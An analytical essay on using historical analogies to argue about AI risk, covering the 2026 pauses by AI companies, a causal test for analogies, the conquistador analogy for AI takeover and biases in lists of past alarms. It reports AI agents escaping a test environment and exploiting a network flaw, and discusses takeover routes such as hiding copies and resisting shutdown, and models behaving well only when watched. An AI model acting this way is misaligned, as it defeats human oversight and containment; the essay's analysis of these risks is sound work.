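The experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared, and the National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules within a few years. Asilomar is therefore evidence that scientists will pause work they *believe* to be dangerous. It can't show that pausing prevents disasters, because there was probably no disaster to prevent.

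In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute made a comparable appeal for AI. Its open letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Prominent researchers signed it, but no leading company agreed to stop. The strong version could still be true, because it requires the heads of the companies to make the call, and they had not signed. But the letter's failure suggests that the biologists' appeal worked partly because it came from the people who would have to wait.

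### The company pauses of 2026

Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that by September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown. Both companies halted some of their work that year.

OpenAI was the first to pause training. In July, one of its research models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its coming model Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks.

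A second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. Accounts of its cause differ. Condon wrote that the decision to pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on September 25, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI published its own account in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* and related reports. That account, as summarised in the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), begins on September 20, when an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and the company shut the task down about two and a half hours later.

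A reader of only the first account might conclude that companies pause when they are publicly embarrassed, while the second suggests that they pause when their containment fails. Anyone arguing from this pause to future ones needs to identify the correct cause, because the two would lead to pauses in different circumstances.

Anthropic's pause did not follow an incident, and in that respect it is closer to Asilomar. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "infeasible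 and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

These pauses largely settle the weak version of the Asilomar claim, that AI developers can voluntarily stop some of their work. Developers have already done it, so the 1975 precedent isn't needed to show that it is possible. The pauses also show that commercial competition doesn't rule out every voluntary pause.

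The strong version gains much less support. Each company halted only its own work, for between eleven days and a couple of months, and other research continued. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both could be right, since a company can lose six weeks on one model while its researchers keep making progress that will go into the next one. The biologists' moratorium was stricter because it stopped the worrying experiments.

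The remaining presumption is that rivals would wait for one another, and Alexander's question can make it testable. A believer in the strong version might agree to become less confident if a competitor begins a much larger training run before Anthropic resumes, and more confident if a second company publicly ties its schedule to Anthropic's. A sceptic could agree that the first event would strengthen their doubts and the second would weaken them. OpenAI said in September that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition would not work as a test, because outsiders could not tell when the company had met it.

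## Testing the similarities and the differences

The strong version of the Asilomar claim depends on a supposed cause, trust among a few laboratories. When an argument names a cause, a critic can ask whether that cause produced the outcome in the source case and whether anything about AI would stop it from working again. Most people ask how alike the two cases are, which is easier to answer but much less useful.

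### Why counting likenesses fails

Carroll and Sørensen (2024), in *Strategy Theory Using Analogy*, imagine someone arguing that Facebook succeeded for the same reasons as the chipmaker Intel. Both companies were huge, dominated their markets and spent heavily on information technology. But by most accounts Intel succeeded because chip research and factories cost so much that only a very large producer could make chips cheaply, and because its proprietary designs locked customers in. Facebook started in a dorm room, and its users stay mainly because their friends are there. The three similarities, though real, are therefore of very little use in judging whether Facebook would succeed.

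Two cases can also look nothing alike but share the cause that matters. In *Tapping Into the Incomparable Power of a Good Analogy*, Levitt (2025) describes a former student of Sørensen's who had become an executive at a ride-hailing company and wanted to know why a single firm tends to dominate wheelchair-accessible rides in most cities. He found the answer in the example of Cemex, a Mexican cement company. Cement plants and adapted vans are both expensive, specialised equipment that can serve only so many customers, so the first firm to invest leaves little room for a second.

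A count of similarities also depends on who makes it, because any two things share countless features and an advocate who needs more likenesses can always find trivial ones. Surface likeness also affects which cases people think of. Gentner describes an experiment in which people had to argue for something by analogy, and the situations they were given matched the plots of popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent used the film, compared with 30 percent when only the underlying relations matched.

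Counting similarities does sometimes work. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Metal points attracted electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no cause connecting the twelve features to the thirteenth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his case to argue that a good analogy does not strictly need a known cause. However, Franklin concluded only that somebody should try the experiment, and French experimenters did so in 1752. Nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment for an AI takeover, so arguments about a takeover have to rely much more on causes.

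### Hesse, Gentner and Bartha

Mary Hesse sorted the features of an analogy into three groups, using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. Her best-known example compares a gas to moving billiard balls. The *positive analogy* consists of the known likenesses, such as moving and colliding. The *negative analogy* consists of the known differences, such as the balls' colour, which gas molecules lack. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the balls that the gas may or may not share. Predictions come from this last group, because we already know whether the gas shares the other features. With advanced AI, the neutral analogy is very large and overlaps with Neustadt and May's "unclear" column.

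*The Material Theory of Induction* quotes Hesse's view that an argument from analogy is weak or invalid if the known differences "tend causally to prevent" the predicted feature. For example, the Earth and the moon are both spheres, but the moon has no atmosphere. If life needs an atmosphere, that difference outweighs any number of similarities in an argument that the moon, like the Earth, has life.

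Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, argued that people understand an analogy such as "the atom is like the solar system" by discarding features of single objects, such as the sun's yellow colour, and keeping relations between objects, such as the planets' revolving around the sun. They prefer relations that belong to a connected system. They therefore carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than a planet, which helps explain why the planet revolves around it, but not the fact that the sun is hotter, which is irrelevant to the orbit.

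A close similarity between two systems can still count against the conclusion it seems to support. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which might suggest that they could live on Mars. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars was more likely to support it. Similarly, the conquistador Cortés had few men and little support from home, and a new AI system might also start out small and isolated. This similarity doesn't strengthen the argument for an AI takeover, because small numbers were an obstacle that Cortés had to overcome.

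The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a two-part test based on causal and similar links. First, the person making the argument must state how the shared features are linked to the outcome in the source case. Second, there must be reason to think the same link could hold in the target case, with no critical difference that blocks it. Bartha then assesses only the arguments that pass both parts, considering how strong the link is, how much of the source case has a counterpart in the target, and whether other analogies agree.

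Bartha's test also explains why a difference that looks fundamental can be harmless. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so we might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The extra dimension would matter only if the proof about squares relied on something that has no counterpart in three dimensions.

John Norton, another philosopher, doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he points out that Galileo saw shadows on the moon like those of mountains on Earth and correctly inferred that the moon had mountains. Depressions on the moon also resemble the Earth's seas, but inferring in the same way that they contain water would be wrong. The fact that light casts shadows in the same way in both places justified Galileo's inference. Norton's objection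 is a good reason not to let a checklist decide whether an analogy holds, but a checklist can still make people state the facts they are relying on.

### Marking each difference

The second step of the check combines these ideas:

1. Write down what caused the outcome in the source case. If historians disagree, write down each serious explanation.
2. List the likenesses and differences, and ask someone who rejects the conclusion to add to both lists.
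3. Work out which cause each difference affects, and mark the difference as breaking, weakening, strengthening or irrelevant.
4. Give a reason for each mark that somebody could show to be false.
5. If nobody knows whether the target case has one of the causes, say so, and write down what would settle it.

Suppose the neighbours' kitchen was late because the builder had taken on too many jobs. If the builder now takes one job at a time, the difference is *breaking* (a "critical difference" in the check), because it removes the cause of the delay. If the builder still takes on too much but has hired a second crew, the difference is *weakening*. A building boom that has doubled the builder's orders is *strengthening*, and the colour of the neighbours' tiles is *irrelevant*.

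A single breaking difference defeats the argument unless something else in the target case would have the same effect as the missing cause. Counting the weakening differences is not enough, because one may matter more than five others.

Gentner reports that people readily notice differences between things that play the same role in both cases, such as a conquistador's sword and an AI's hacking tools. Features with no counterpart, such as an AI's ability to copy itself, are probably harder to notice, so whoever lists the differences should look for them deliberately.

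Carroll and Sørensen's procedure for business strategy is similar. The analyst starts with the outcome in the source case, works back to its causes, and then looks for a counterpart to each cause in the target. Their main example is Glassdoor, a website where employees review employers, which its founders pitched to investors as "Tripadvisor for jobs". Carroll and Sørensen list six similarities, including free access, star ratings and income from advertising, and three differences: users want jobs instead of holidays, a bad job does more harm than a bad hotel, and employees are more reluctant than tourists to complain in public.

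How much these differences matter depends on why Tripadvisor succeeded. One explanation is that huge numbers of travellers write reviews for free, which makes the site cheap to run and gives readers many points of view. Employees' reluctance to write reviews weakens that part of the analogy, but so many people have jobs that Glassdoor could still collect plenty of them. A second explanation is that hotels bid against one another for advertising because they have rooms to fill every night. Employers have vacancies less often, and no two vacancies are quite alike. This difference weakens the revenue forecast but doesn't affect the forecast about reviews.

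When a cause is missing, an executive can try to supply it, for instance by finding a way to reassure nervous employees. An executive can also reasonably pick Tripadvisor for comparison because it succeeded. A forecaster can do neither, because a forecast has to describe what will probably happen, and picking cases by their outcomes biases it. Carroll and Sørensen recommend repeating the comparison with a company that failed, and forecasters should do the same. If the failed company matches just as well, the similarities probably do not explain the success.

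### One analogy, several mappings

Nobody can identify the differences between two cases without knowing who in the source case corresponds to whom in the target. People who accept the same analogy may disagree about these matches without realising it. Spellman and Holyoak (1992) tested for such disagreement in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* On January 17 and 18, 1991, just after the Gulf War began, they told 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam Hussein was analogous to Hitler, then asked for the best match in the Second World War for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President Bush.

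Only 42 students gave answers complete enough for the main analysis. Of these, 21 matched Bush with Franklin Roosevelt and the America of 1991 with the America of the 1940s. Another 13 matched Bush with Churchill and America with Britain. The other eight mixed the two, for example by matching Bush with Churchill but America with the America of the 1940s. The choice affected other matches too. Among students who matched America with itself and gave an answer for Saudi Arabia, half matched Saudi Arabia with Britain. None of the students who matched America with Britain did.

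The two main mappings support different arguments. Britain declared war in 1939, months before Churchill became prime minister, because Germany had attacked Poland. Bush was also going to war over an attack on another country, Kuwait. Roosevelt's America supplied the Allies with weapons but entered the war only after Japan attacked it, and Iraq had not attacked the United States. The objection that America had not been attacked is therefore serious if Bush is matched with Roosevelt, but much less important if he is matched with Churchill. The students had to accept the comparison with Hitler for the sake of the exercise, so the study shows how people fill in an analogy, not whether it persuaded them to support the war.

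The European conquests can map onto AI in at least two ways. In the first, which Daniel Kokotajlo's argument uses, Cortés represents the AI system. In the second, Cortés represents a company or a general, and his horses and steel represent AI. The second mapping supports a fear that a few people will seize power with the help of obedient machines, but gives no reason to think the machines will stop obeying.

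### The conquest analogy

Kokotajlo was answering people who thought an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. His argument is roughly this: "Between 1506 and the 1530s, small Spanish and Portuguese forces under Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque took control of large regions. They could do so because modest advantages in technology and experience let them win battles and allies one after another. An AI could have similar advantages over people, so it could take over without starting out stronger than its opponents."

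This is a claim about what could happen. Kokotajlo concedes at the start of *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that he is not a historian and that the cases do not prove anything about AI. The main dispute has been over what caused the takeovers, and critics have focused on disease.

Europeans carried smallpox and other infections to which the peoples of the Americas had no immunity. Since the 1960s and 1970s many historians, following Alfred Crosby and others, have treated these epidemics as a leading cause of the conquests. If they are right, the conquerors might have failed without the epidemics, and the analogy would lose much of its support.

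The first of Kokotajlo's three replies was that Cortés controlled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in November 1519 and claimed to rule through the captive emperor, although the historian Matthew Restall doubts that the emperor had lost control. The Aztecs drove the Spaniards out in the summer of 1520. Smallpox struck the city that autumn and killed the new emperor, and Cortés took the city after a siege in 1521. This order of events supports both sides, because Cortés got remarkably far without the epidemic but made his lasting conquest after it.

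His second reply was that disease could not have reduced the Aztecs' strength by more than about 90 percent, which would still have left the Spaniards vastly outnumbered. Matthew Barnett, one of the critics, answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people can hardly function. The loss they were both arguing about took most of a century. The first epidemic killed a much smaller share, though historians' estimates vary widely, and it also killed many of Cortés's allies.

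The third reply was that disease did not help the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean. That is true, and it is the best evidence that small forces can succeed without an epidemic. But Afonso mostly captured ports, such as Goa and Malacca, and did not come to rule an inland empire of millions, so the case without an epidemic also had a much smaller outcome.

Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos. He then made numbered predictions, with probabilities, about what he would learn from William Prescott's histories of the conquests, and scored himself after reading them. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10 percent chance of success without the disease, and possibly more than 50 percent. After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat. Writing down predictions first was a good safeguard. But Prescott published in the 1840s, long before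 historians gave disease the importance they do now, so his books were a weak test of how much it mattered.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as largely a matter of persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. In the discussion afterward, he said that Cortés's army was 98 percent native allies. With about 900 Spaniards at the siege of Tenochtitlan, that percentage implies an army of roughly 45,000. Most of the allies had their own reasons to fight. The people of Tlaxcala had been at war with the Aztecs for decades, and they sheltered Cortés after his expulsion when they could have finished him off.

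This supports Kokotajlo's picture of how takeovers work, but "a small force conquered an empire" is a misleading summary, because a large coalition conquered the empire and a small force ended up in charge of the coalition. The matching question for AI is whether groups of people would strengthen an AI system to beat their rivals. Companies and governments already adopt AI for that purpose, but they think of it as a tool they control, whereas the Tlaxcalans knew they were dealing with an armed foreign power. We don't know whether people would keep helping an AI that had openly turned against its owners, so that question belongs to the neutral analogy.

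The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, but Kokotajlo stresses their limits. The guns took about two minutes to reload, many Spanish soldiers exchanged their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, and the Aztecs came close to wiping out the Spaniards several times. From his reading, he ranks horses first and guns well behind, and he adds the small warships the Spaniards built for the lake around Tenochtitlan. Some military historians think the technological gap was much wider than he does, since Aztec armies had no iron weapons or cavalry.

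Kokotajlo also asks whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He doubts it, and attributes the rest of the Spanish advantage to experience. Pizarro had talked to Cortés before setting out for Peru, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs and let their emperor walk into an ambush. But a simpler explanation for part of Pizarro's success is that the Incas had just fought a civil war, which probably began after an epidemic killed the previous emperor.

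The table marks the main differences between the conquests and an attempted takeover by an AI system.

| Difference | Cause it affects | Mark | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No epidemic comes with AI | Loss of leaders and soldiers among the defenders | Breaking for Mexico and Peru if disease was necessary; otherwise weakening | The Aztecs expelled Cortés before smallpox reached the city and lost to him afterwards |
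| People build AI and can test it | The defenders' ignorance | Weakening | The Incas had no warning, while developers look for dangerous behaviour, though they can miss it |
| Several companies have similar AI | The attackers' technological lead | Weakening | Defenders could use comparable systems; the Aztecs could not make steel or breed horses in time |
| AI runs on computers that people own | The ability to recover from defeat | Breaking for as long as people can find and switch off every copy | Cortés survived his expulsion because he had somewhere to retreat to |
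| AI can copy itself | The attackers' small numbers | Strengthening | Cortés had to wait for ships, while software with enough computers can multiply quickly |
| AI has no use for gold | None in this claim | Irrelevant | The Spaniards' motive explains why they tried, and the claim is about whether an attempt could succeed |

The fourth difference looks most important. An AI that people can reliably shut down has no refuge like the one Cortés had in Tlaxcala, so the conquest of Mexico gives little reason to think it could win. The difference would mostly disappear if the AI could hide copies of itself, or if its owners refused to switch it off because they depended on it. The last row would change if someone used the conquests to argue that a takeover is likely, because then it would matter whether AI systems have any motive to attempt one.

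Kokotajlo's modest conclusion passes this test. The conquests are real counterexamples to the idea that a conqueror must begin with more power than everyone else combined, and a counterexample can refute a general rule even if it resembles AI only loosely. The conquests support the view that a small AI would probably succeed much less strongly, because its success would depend on causes that may be missing or that nobody can yet observe.

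### Two opposite complaints

Barnett also raised a broader objection in 2024, arguing that people who worry about AI use analogies that seem to contain a model of how AI systems will behave but don't. He listed comparisons with alien species, octopuses, engineered viruses and the sorcerer's apprentice. He also criticized a comparison, repeated by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that may attack its owner once it grows up. Barnett asked why a chimpanzee should be a better comparison than a golden retriever. He accepted that analogies can explain an idea or show that something is possible, but wanted people to base arguments about how likely it is on the details of AI itself.

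Barnett is right that the chimpanzee analogy proves nothing as it stands, but we can improve it by answering his own question. A golden retriever is safer because people have bred dogs for tameness over thousands of years, whereas a kind upbringing does not change a chimpanzee's inherited temperament. So we should ask whether training an AI is more like breeding or upbringing. Developers alter the system itself and discard versions that behave badly, which resembles breeding. But they can select only for behaviour they observe, so they might end up with a system that behaves well only when it is being watched. The analogy has helped us find an argument about the details of AI, which is what Barnett wanted.

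A critic also replied to Barnett that forecasts based on current trends are a less solid alternative to analogies than they sound. The systems being forecast do not exist yet, so these forecasts also rely on a judgment that the future will resemble the past in some chosen respect. An analogy at least lets readers see what the comparison is.

In 2026 some sceptics made the reverse complaint, that believers in AI catastrophe can answer any reassuring precedent with "AI is different". Believers can say that superintelligence belongs to no past class of technologies and that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle. The sceptics said that nobody has described the future system in enough detail to rule out whatever difference the argument needs, so no evidence from history or present AI could count against the belief. They added that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even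 with full archives, so armchair predictions about a technology without precedent deserve little trust.

Defenders of such predictions reply that some differences are real. AI can already do some office work, which television never could, so it would be odd to conclude from television's example that AI cannot automate all of it.

Anyone who relies on a likeness or a difference has to name the cause that it preserves or changes. "AI is like a chimpanzee" and "AI is different" both fail this requirement. Electric lighting, for example, is a reassuring precedent because it became fairly safe as engineers learned from fires. A critic could object that a faulty wire burns down one building, after which engineers can fix the others, whereas a capable AI might do irreversible damage the first time it fails. This is a better objection than "superintelligence is unlike a light bulb" because it identifies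 what made lighting safe, the chance to learn from accidents, and explains why AI developers might not have it. A sceptic of AI risk can dispute the objection by pointing to AI failures that developers caught and corrected, and a believer can answer that those systems were too weak to do irreversible damage.

Someone who cites past technologies as reassurance must also say why they turned out safely. Otherwise critics have no proposed cause to examine, and the person offering the reassurance has little basis for objecting to an equally vague reply. Historians' disagreement about causes remains a real difficulty, as the argument about smallpox shows. It is a reason to mark the differences separately under each serious explanation and to trust the conclusion more if it holds under all of them.

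## Choosing cases without choosing the answer

An analogy can have all the right causes and still mislead if its user looked only at cases that ended one way. For example, someone who studies only how Cortés won will not learn how many similar expeditions failed. The third step of the check therefore deals with how people find their cases.

### Selection on the outcome

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes examined a popular theory that poor countries grow faster when their governments repress trade unions. Its supporters had mostly studied fast growers such as South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, where unions were weak. Geddes looked at a much larger set of developing countries, including those that had grown slowly. Many of the slow growers had repressed unions too, and across the whole set she found almost no link between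 repression and growth.

The earlier researchers had chosen cases because of how they ended, a mistake called *selection on the outcome*. The family planning a kitchen would make the same mistake if they researched their builder on a website for complaints, because nearly every job described there would have gone badly, however good the builder was. Geddes thought studies of successes were still useful because they can suggest a cause, but a researcher who wants to test that cause also needs the failures.

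Sometimes the historical record is already skewed by *survivorship*, meaning that cases that lasted or succeeded are easier to find than the others. Cortés is much better known than Pánfilo de Narváez, who landed in Florida in 1528 with about 400 men, nearly as many as Cortés had at first. Eight years later, four survivors of Narváez's expedition reached Spanish territory in Mexico.

People also stop searching when they find a convenient case. In the 1970s an American company wanted to build an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, where tankers would have faced fog and strong tides. Officials approved the plan by analogy with a single port, Milford Haven in Wales, which had handled large tankers since about 1960. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground at the entrance to Milford Haven and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

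The officials were wrong to rely on one port's record. A port that averages one major spill every thirty years still has about a 60 percent chance of getting through any fifteen years without one. Records from many ports would have given a much better estimate. The spill does not prove that the officials had underestimated the risk at Eastport, where nobody ever built the refinery.

### The climate alarm study

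Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, forecasting researchers who doubted that global warming was dangerous, tried to count past alarms systematically. They used structured analogies, a method in which experts propose past cases and a fixed rule turns the outcomes into a forecast. To find other cases of widespread alarm over serious harm that only costly measures could prevent, they searched the literature and asked experts, including people who accepted the warnings about the climate.

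Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, reports that they obtained 71 proposals. They kept a case if its outcome was known and the alarm met three conditions:

1. It rested on forecasts of human catastrophe caused by the effects of human activity on the physical environment.
2. Experts, politicians and the media endorsed it.
3. It came with calls for strong action.

Twenty-six cases passed, from Malthus's prediction of famine in 1798 to fears about mobile phone masts in 2008. Green and Armstrong each coded the cases, rating a forecast +1 if it was accurate, 0 if there was little or no effect, and −1 if it got the direction wrong. No forecast received +1. Governments had acted in 23 cases, and the two men judged the action harmful in 20 of them and effective in none.

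*Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011) presented these findings to a committee of the US Congress as preliminary, but still recommended that the government stop funding climate research. *Forecasting global climate change* (Green and Armstrong, 2014) predicted that the average global temperature would stay within half a degree Celsius of its 2013 level for the rest of the century. In 2024, an exceptionally hot year, the average was already more than half a degree above the 2013 level.

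Green and Armstrong did well to write down their conditions, ask opponents for cases, publish their codes and invite other people to recode the list, but they were less careful in applying the conditions. The 26 cases include listeria in cheese and salmonella in eggs, and it is hard to see either as a forecast of human catastrophe.

Green and Armstrong included warnings that came true but coded them as false alarms. Ozone depletion is on their list twice, once for supersonic airliners and once for CFCs, the chemicals formerly used in refrigerators and spray cans. They coded lead in petrol, asbestos, acid rain and second-hand smoke as false alarms too.

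They dismissed the warning about CFCs partly because the sea releases 400 times as much chlorine as CFC production did at its peak. But rain washes most sea salt out of the air, whereas CFCs do not dissolve in rain, so they eventually reach the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them down and frees their chlorine. They also wrote that no scientific evidence showed harm from leaded petrol in practice. Yet children's blood lead fell steeply as countries phased out leaded petrol, and researchers have linked even low levels of lead in the blood to lost IQ. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* includes a chapter on leaded petrol among its lessons from health hazards.

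How asbestos is coded depends on which forecast the coder picks. Green and Armstrong accepted that asbestos had given workers lung cancer, but they coded a forecast of millions of deaths in the general population. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Someone who instead coded the warning "asbestos kills" would have to mark it accurate.

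A warning that persuades people to prevent a harm looks false to a coder who checks only whether the harm occurred. For example, scientists warned that skin cancer would increase if the world kept producing CFCs, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production. To judge that warning, the coder has to ask what would have happened without the cuts, which requires knowing about causes as well as having a record of events.

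In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) liked the general approach but disputed the coding of the two cases he knew something about. Green and Armstrong had given −1 to the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer. Gelman thought the consensus was that wiring has no effect, which should be coded 0. They had also given −1 to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. On their scale, this implies that radon in homes prevents cancer. Gelman, who had researched home radon in the 1990s, understood that it was believed to cause several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States.

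He also questioned whether advice to test one's house amounts to substantial government intervention, and whether such limited dangers belong in the same class as global warming. A commenter, Phil, recoded radon as +1 because the best studies find more lung cancer at around the level where the US government recommends action. He also changed the code for the policy's effect from harmful to uncertain. Another commenter noticed that only one of the four codes for a government's policy was positive.

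### The opposite study

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that earlier writers had called false alarms and checked each against scientific reviews. They confirmed only four as false alarms: the 1976 swine flu programme, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of corn. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled.

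Hansen and Tickner disagreed with Green and Armstrong about acid rain, though both pairs cited the same American research programme. Green and Armstrong reported that it had found little environmental damage. Hansen and Tickner cited its 1996 assessment, which found harm to sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States. Both descriptions can be accurate, since most forests were not known to be affected. How the case is coded therefore depends on how much damage must occur for a forecast to count as right.

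Definitions mattered just as much. Hansen and Tickner counted an alarm as false only if regulators had acted on it and scientists later had at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent. A critic writing for Cambridge Network made a good objection to the requirement for preventive action. The claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism frightened many parents, but this definition excludes it because no government restricted the vaccine.

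Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. Their method can't support that conclusion, because the ignored warnings came mostly from a European Environment Agency collection whose editors had selected cases where governments acted too late. The agency and Green also disagree about how to interpret some cases. The European Environment Agency's *EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making* (2002) uses CFCs and mad cow disease as examples of policy made under uncertainty or while evidence was neglected, but Green counts both as false alarms.

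### What none out of 26 could prove

Suppose Green and Armstrong had drawn their 26 cases at random from all past alarms and coded every one correctly. The true share of accurate alarms could still be well above zero. Call that share *r*. The chance that one alarm is false is 1 − *r*, and the chance that 26 independent alarms are all false is (1 − *r*)^26. The highest share that the data do not rule out at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

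(1 − *r*)^26 = 0.05

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/26) ≈ 0.11

Even if one alarm in nine (11 percent) were accurate, a random sample of 26 would contain no accurate ones about one time in twenty. An 11 percent chance of catastrophe would justify a lot of precaution. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true limit would be somewhat higher because the 26 cases are not fully independent. For example, three of them are predictions that population growth will cause famine.

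Recoding or adding a few cases also changes the result a great deal. The table starts with the original codes, then recodes radon alone, then radon together with CFCs, lead, asbestos, acid rain and second-hand smoke. The last two rows keep those six changes and add new cases.

| Version of the list | Accurate alarms | Share | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As Green and Armstrong coded it | 0 of 26 | 0% | 11% |
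| Radon recoded | 1 of 26 | 4% | 17% |
| Six cases recoded | 6 of 26 | 23% | 41% |
| Six recoded, four confirmed warnings added | 10 of 30 | 33% | 50% |
| Six recoded, 26 unfounded food scares added | 6 of 52 | 12% | 22% |

It is easy to think of cases to add to the list. An environmentalist could propose overfishing, since fisheries have collapsed in Canada, California and Scotland. A sceptic could argue that a list that includes listeria should also include many other food scares. The upper limits account only for chance variation in a random sample, not for errors from leaving out cases like these, and here the choice of cases and codes matters much more than chance.

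### Panics and precedents in the AI debate

People who want to calm fears about AI often list past panics about technology, as Andreessen did. Victorian doctors warned that cycling would give women "bicycle face", and in 1954 the US Senate held hearings on whether comic books turned children into delinquents. Such a list is a reason to treat widespread fear as weak evidence of danger, but it can't be used to estimate how often warnings are wrong. People call a fear a panic only once they believe it was unfounded, so these lists leave out warnings that proved correct, such as the physician Alice Hamilton's in 1925 about the dangers of leaded petrol.

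The historical record also can't include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. Any list of past cases will therefore show no human extinctions, whether the danger was large or small. This doesn't mean the danger was large, but it makes our survival so far weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

James Miller's January 2026 catalogue, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, has the opposite bias because it collects only cases that ended in serious harm. Its many examples of a stronger party taking control include the Norman conquest of England, the Manchu conquest of China and the European partition of Africa. A section on systems that people cannot switch off covers air traffic control, hospital record software and the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure system from 1989 that still directs traffic between the internet's networks.

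Some of these patterns have well-known exceptions. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and kept its independence through the partition of Africa. Japan hired thousands of foreign experts in the late nineteenth century, learned what it wanted from them and remained in charge. In 1983 the operators of the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, replaced its basic protocol on a fixed date, although the network was tiny by today's standards. When a reader raised the subject, Miller agreed that including successful defences would have made the article stronger.

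Miller's cases show that each pattern has occurred, and Miller describes how it came about in enough detail for a reader to look for the same causes in AI. But Miller also concludes that "again and again" the losers were people who let a more capable force inside their defences. To know whether doing so is dangerous, we would need to count the people who did it and came to no harm. For the conquests, a fairer list might include every European expedition of fewer than 1,000 soldiers that invaded foreign territory between 1492 and 1600, including Narváez's as well as Cortés's.

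*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* similarly argues that stories convey risks well but predict badly, because most are too specific to be probable. A list of vivid cases also predicts badly if readers treat its length as a measure of likelihood.

However, one harmful case is enough to show that a harm is possible, which no number of harmless cases can disprove. Miller's list of precedents therefore supports the modest claim that the risks deserve attention better than a list of panics supports the claim that they don't, though neither is enough to estimate how likely harm is.

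### Disputes over the reference class

Even a complete and well-coded set of cases may be the wrong set. The logician John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that any individual thing belongs to many classes, and that the same outcome often occurs at different rates in those classes. Advanced AI is a new technology, and new technologies have never wiped out humanity. It may also become more intelligent than people, and the arrival of humans, who were more intelligent than other animals, went badly for many large species. In arguments about AI, each side tends to answer the other's class with one that better suits its own conclusion, an exchange known as "reference class tennis".

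Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes that could be a starting point for estimating the risk from superhuman AI. People have cited classes such as the impact of human intelligence, corporations and today's most advanced AI systems. Freitas-Groff knew of no earlier attempt to collect them and attributed this largely to superhuman AI being unprecedented. Collecting rival classes is already better than defending a favourite, because it shows how much the risk estimate depends on which class is chosen.

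A narrower class resembles advanced AI more closely but contains fewer cases, so similarity alone cannot settle which class to use. The class of all inventions has thousands of members, most of them irrelevant, while the class of inventions that can plan and write software contains only AI. It helps to ask what caused the outcome in each class. New technologies were mostly controllable because people could switch them off, repair them and learn from accidents. Humans overpowered other animals because they could plan and cooperate in ways the animals could not counter. Deciding which set of causes will apply to advanced AI requires evidence about AI itself, because counting cases cannot show this.

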